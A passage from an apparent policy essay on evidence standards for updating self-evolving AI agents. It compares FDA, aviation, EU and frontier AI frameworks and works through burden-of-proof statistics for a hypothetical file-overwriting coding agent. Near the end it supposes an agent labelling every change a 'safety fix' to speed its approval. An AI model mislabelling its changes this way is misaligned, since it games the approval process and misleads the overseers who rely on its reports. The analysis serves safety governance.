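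| US medical devices | Those listed in an authorised plan | The device is safe and effective, and the plan will keep it so | The FDA checks the plan, and the manufacturer tests the updates | A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan |
| US and European aviation | Retraining before approval, with no settled route for learning in service | The finished model meets its safety requirements | The aviation authority | A retrained model |
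| UL 4600 | Any that the safety case covers | The safety case supports its claims | An independent assessor | A change or measurement that undermines the case |
| EU type approval of automated driving | Updates that leave the approved features unaffected | The vehicle meets the rules, and any simulation used is credible | The approval authority | An update that affects an approved feature |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Those defined in the first assessment | The system meets the Act's requirements | The developer or an outside body, depending on the system | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |

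The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. An agent that repairs ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk.

### Frontier AI: publishing a method and meeting a standard

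California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law does not set a maximum probability of catastrophe or a minimum number of tests, so a company can comply by publishing a weak standard and keeping to it. The company must also publish a report before releasing a substantially modified model, but it decides which modifications are substantial and explains how in its framework.

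In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework meant to satisfy both this law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. The company reaches a decision on release roughly as follows:

1. It tests whether the model's abilities have reached a new tier of risk, with outside experts and attackers providing further evidence. If it can't rule out that the model has reached the tier, it may treat the model as having done so.
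2. It adds safeguards suited to that tier and judges how much risk remains.
3. If the remaining risk is more than it considers acceptable, it does not release the model without further safeguards.
4. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

OpenAI treats the result of a single capability test as the minimum a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. This caution is especially relevant to a self-evolving agent, which may write those tools and prompts itself. The fourth step could also be useful. For the coding agent, the record might state that the reasoning fails once the agent gains another way to access the disk.

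The framework sets no maximum acceptable probability of harm. The decision about a tier rests on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement. The framework is about severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm from an agent that overwrote one customer's files every day would be well below that level.

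The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. A company that signs must explain to the EU's AI Office why its model's risk is acceptable, and must revise that explanation if a later change undermines it. The code is closer to an evidential standard than California's law is, because a regulator receives the company's reasoning and can question it. But the company still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

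Illinois's audit law, SB 315, provides for a reviewer from outside the company. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, lists it among the state measures that OpenAI supports. Lehane also endorsed two California bills that had passed the legislature by September 2026. One would create a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and the other would set rules on auditors' independence and accountability.

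An audit's findings depend on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework can discover that it skipped a test, but not that the test was too easy. Feakins and colleagues' warning about paper safety applies here, because a company could pass every such audit with complete records of weak evidence. The FDA's reviewers, by contrast, can refuse to authorise a plan whose tests they consider too weak.

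Companies have also made commitments that go beyond these laws. Lehane states that OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a new model called Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. He adds that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. A company can generally rewrite a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient. According to Semafor, version 3 dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

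### Who has to prove what

These differences stem from a dispute over the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The alternative is to let them proceed unless someone shows that the system is dangerous, and the choice between the two matters most when the evidence is inconclusive.

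Suppose the coding agent does 30,000 independent test tasks, and the limit is 1 overwrite per 10,000 tasks. Each side has to support its claim with 95% confidence.

| Overwrites in 30,000 tasks | If the developer must show safety | If a critic must show danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release | Release |
| 1 to 6 | Do not release | Release |
| 7 or more | Do not release | Do not release |

Both rules can lead to wrong decisions. If a critic has to show danger, an agent that overwrites files at twice the permitted rate has about a 61% chance of being released. If the developer has to show safety, an agent that overwrites files at half the permitted rate has about a 78% chance of being rejected.

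The main argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that she controls the evidence. If a critic has to show danger, the developer benefits from running fewer tests. With only 1,000 tasks, testing would fail to show danger about 74% of the time, even for an agent that overwrites files at ten times the permitted rate. Requiring the developer to show safety makes weak testing count against her. She also knows more about the agent and gains from its release, so it is fair to expect her to pay for the tests.

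The main objection to requiring such evidence is that developers can't feasibly test some claims. Nobody can run 3 billion failure-free hours on a single new system, so requiring that would amount to a ban. A ban may be right for an agent that could cause a catastrophe, but it also has drawbacks, especially if the agent would have replaced a worse system. Critics of a proposed medical device, for example, should compare it with the care patients receive now rather than with perfect care.

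OpenAI's commitments differ in where they place the burden of proof. The promise to stop when a risk is unacceptable takes effect only after someone has concluded that it is. Lehane takes a stricter position on fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build successive generations of AI on their own. He writes that OpenAI should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". That makes the company responsible for showing that it is safe, although he does not specify what evidence would be enough.

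A competitor's progress can also affect the decision. As Semafor and Transformer reported, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it had no significant lead over its rivals. The usual defence is that pausing alone may let less careful companies get ahead. That may justify continuing, but it isn't evidence that the system is safe. A company that makes this argument should state separately how dangerous it believes its system is.

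### Stricter standards for worse harms

Much of the dispute becomes easier to settle if the standard depends on what could go wrong. Let $q$ be the probability that an update is unsafe, $B$ the benefit if it is safe and $H$ the harm if it is not. Releasing the update does more good than harm on average if

$$(1-q)B > qH, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

The developer can accept up to a 10% chance that the update is unsafe if the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit, but only a 0.1% chance if it would be 999 times as large.

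Reversibility reduces $H$. If monitoring would detect the larger harm early, and restoring the old version would prevent 99% of it, the acceptable probability would rise from 0.1% to about 9%. This higher limit is suitable for an update that makes the agent slow or its repairs clumsy. The 0.1% limit still applies if the agent could delete the only copy of a database.

According to Mondaq, the FDA's 2026 discussion paper also proposes judging a device by how serious an incorrect output would be, along with how independently the device acts. A device that displays a risk score would face less demanding requirements than one that prescribes medicine, partly because a clinician has a chance to catch its errors before they reach the patient.

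A self-evolving agent can move between categories. The coding agent might begin by suggesting repairs for a programmer to approve, then write a tool that applies them directly. If the developer classified it by what version 1 does, the standard would be too weak for version 12, so she should classify it by the worst action its permissions allow. This also gives her a reason to keep those permissions narrow, because an agent that cannot reach live databases needs less evidence of safety.

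### When the standard delays a repair

A demanding standard can also harm people by delaying an update that would have protected them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, warns that poorly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients. The Chamber represents device manufacturers, who would gain from lighter rules, but it acknowledges that rules can be too lenient as well as too strict. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that without good change plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements to surgical AI.

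The problem is most serious for safety fixes. Suppose the coding agent is already in use, does 10,000 tasks a day and has a fault that overwrites a file in 1 task in 1,000. Testing a repair on 60,000 tasks would take 100 computers about four days, during which the faulty version would overwrite about 40 files. Suppose also that the repair has a 5% chance of containing a new fault that overwrites a file in 1 task in 100. If the developer releases it at once, the expected number of overwrites over the same four days is only about 20, but there is a 95% chance of none and a 5% chance of about 400.

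Her third option is to switch the agent off until the tests are complete. Her customers would lose four days of service but no files. Strict standards therefore do the least harm when people can manage without the system for a while. A hospital may not be able to switch off its patient monitors so easily, and delaying a repair could then be more dangerous than releasing it early.

A developer can reduce delays to repairs by preparing for them. Her plan could authorise her to restore an earlier version, disable a tool or withdraw a permission, and she could test each action in advance. The FDA already asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for returning devices to a previous version. Under its general guidance on software changes, most updates that only strengthen cybersecurity do not need a new application.

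Such exemptions need limits, because even removing something can do damage, for instance if the agent loses access to a database halfway through moving it. Someone other than the agent also has to decide what counts as a safety fix. If the agent could apply that label itself and the label sped up approval, selecting for accepted changes would favour versions of the agent that call every change a safety fix.
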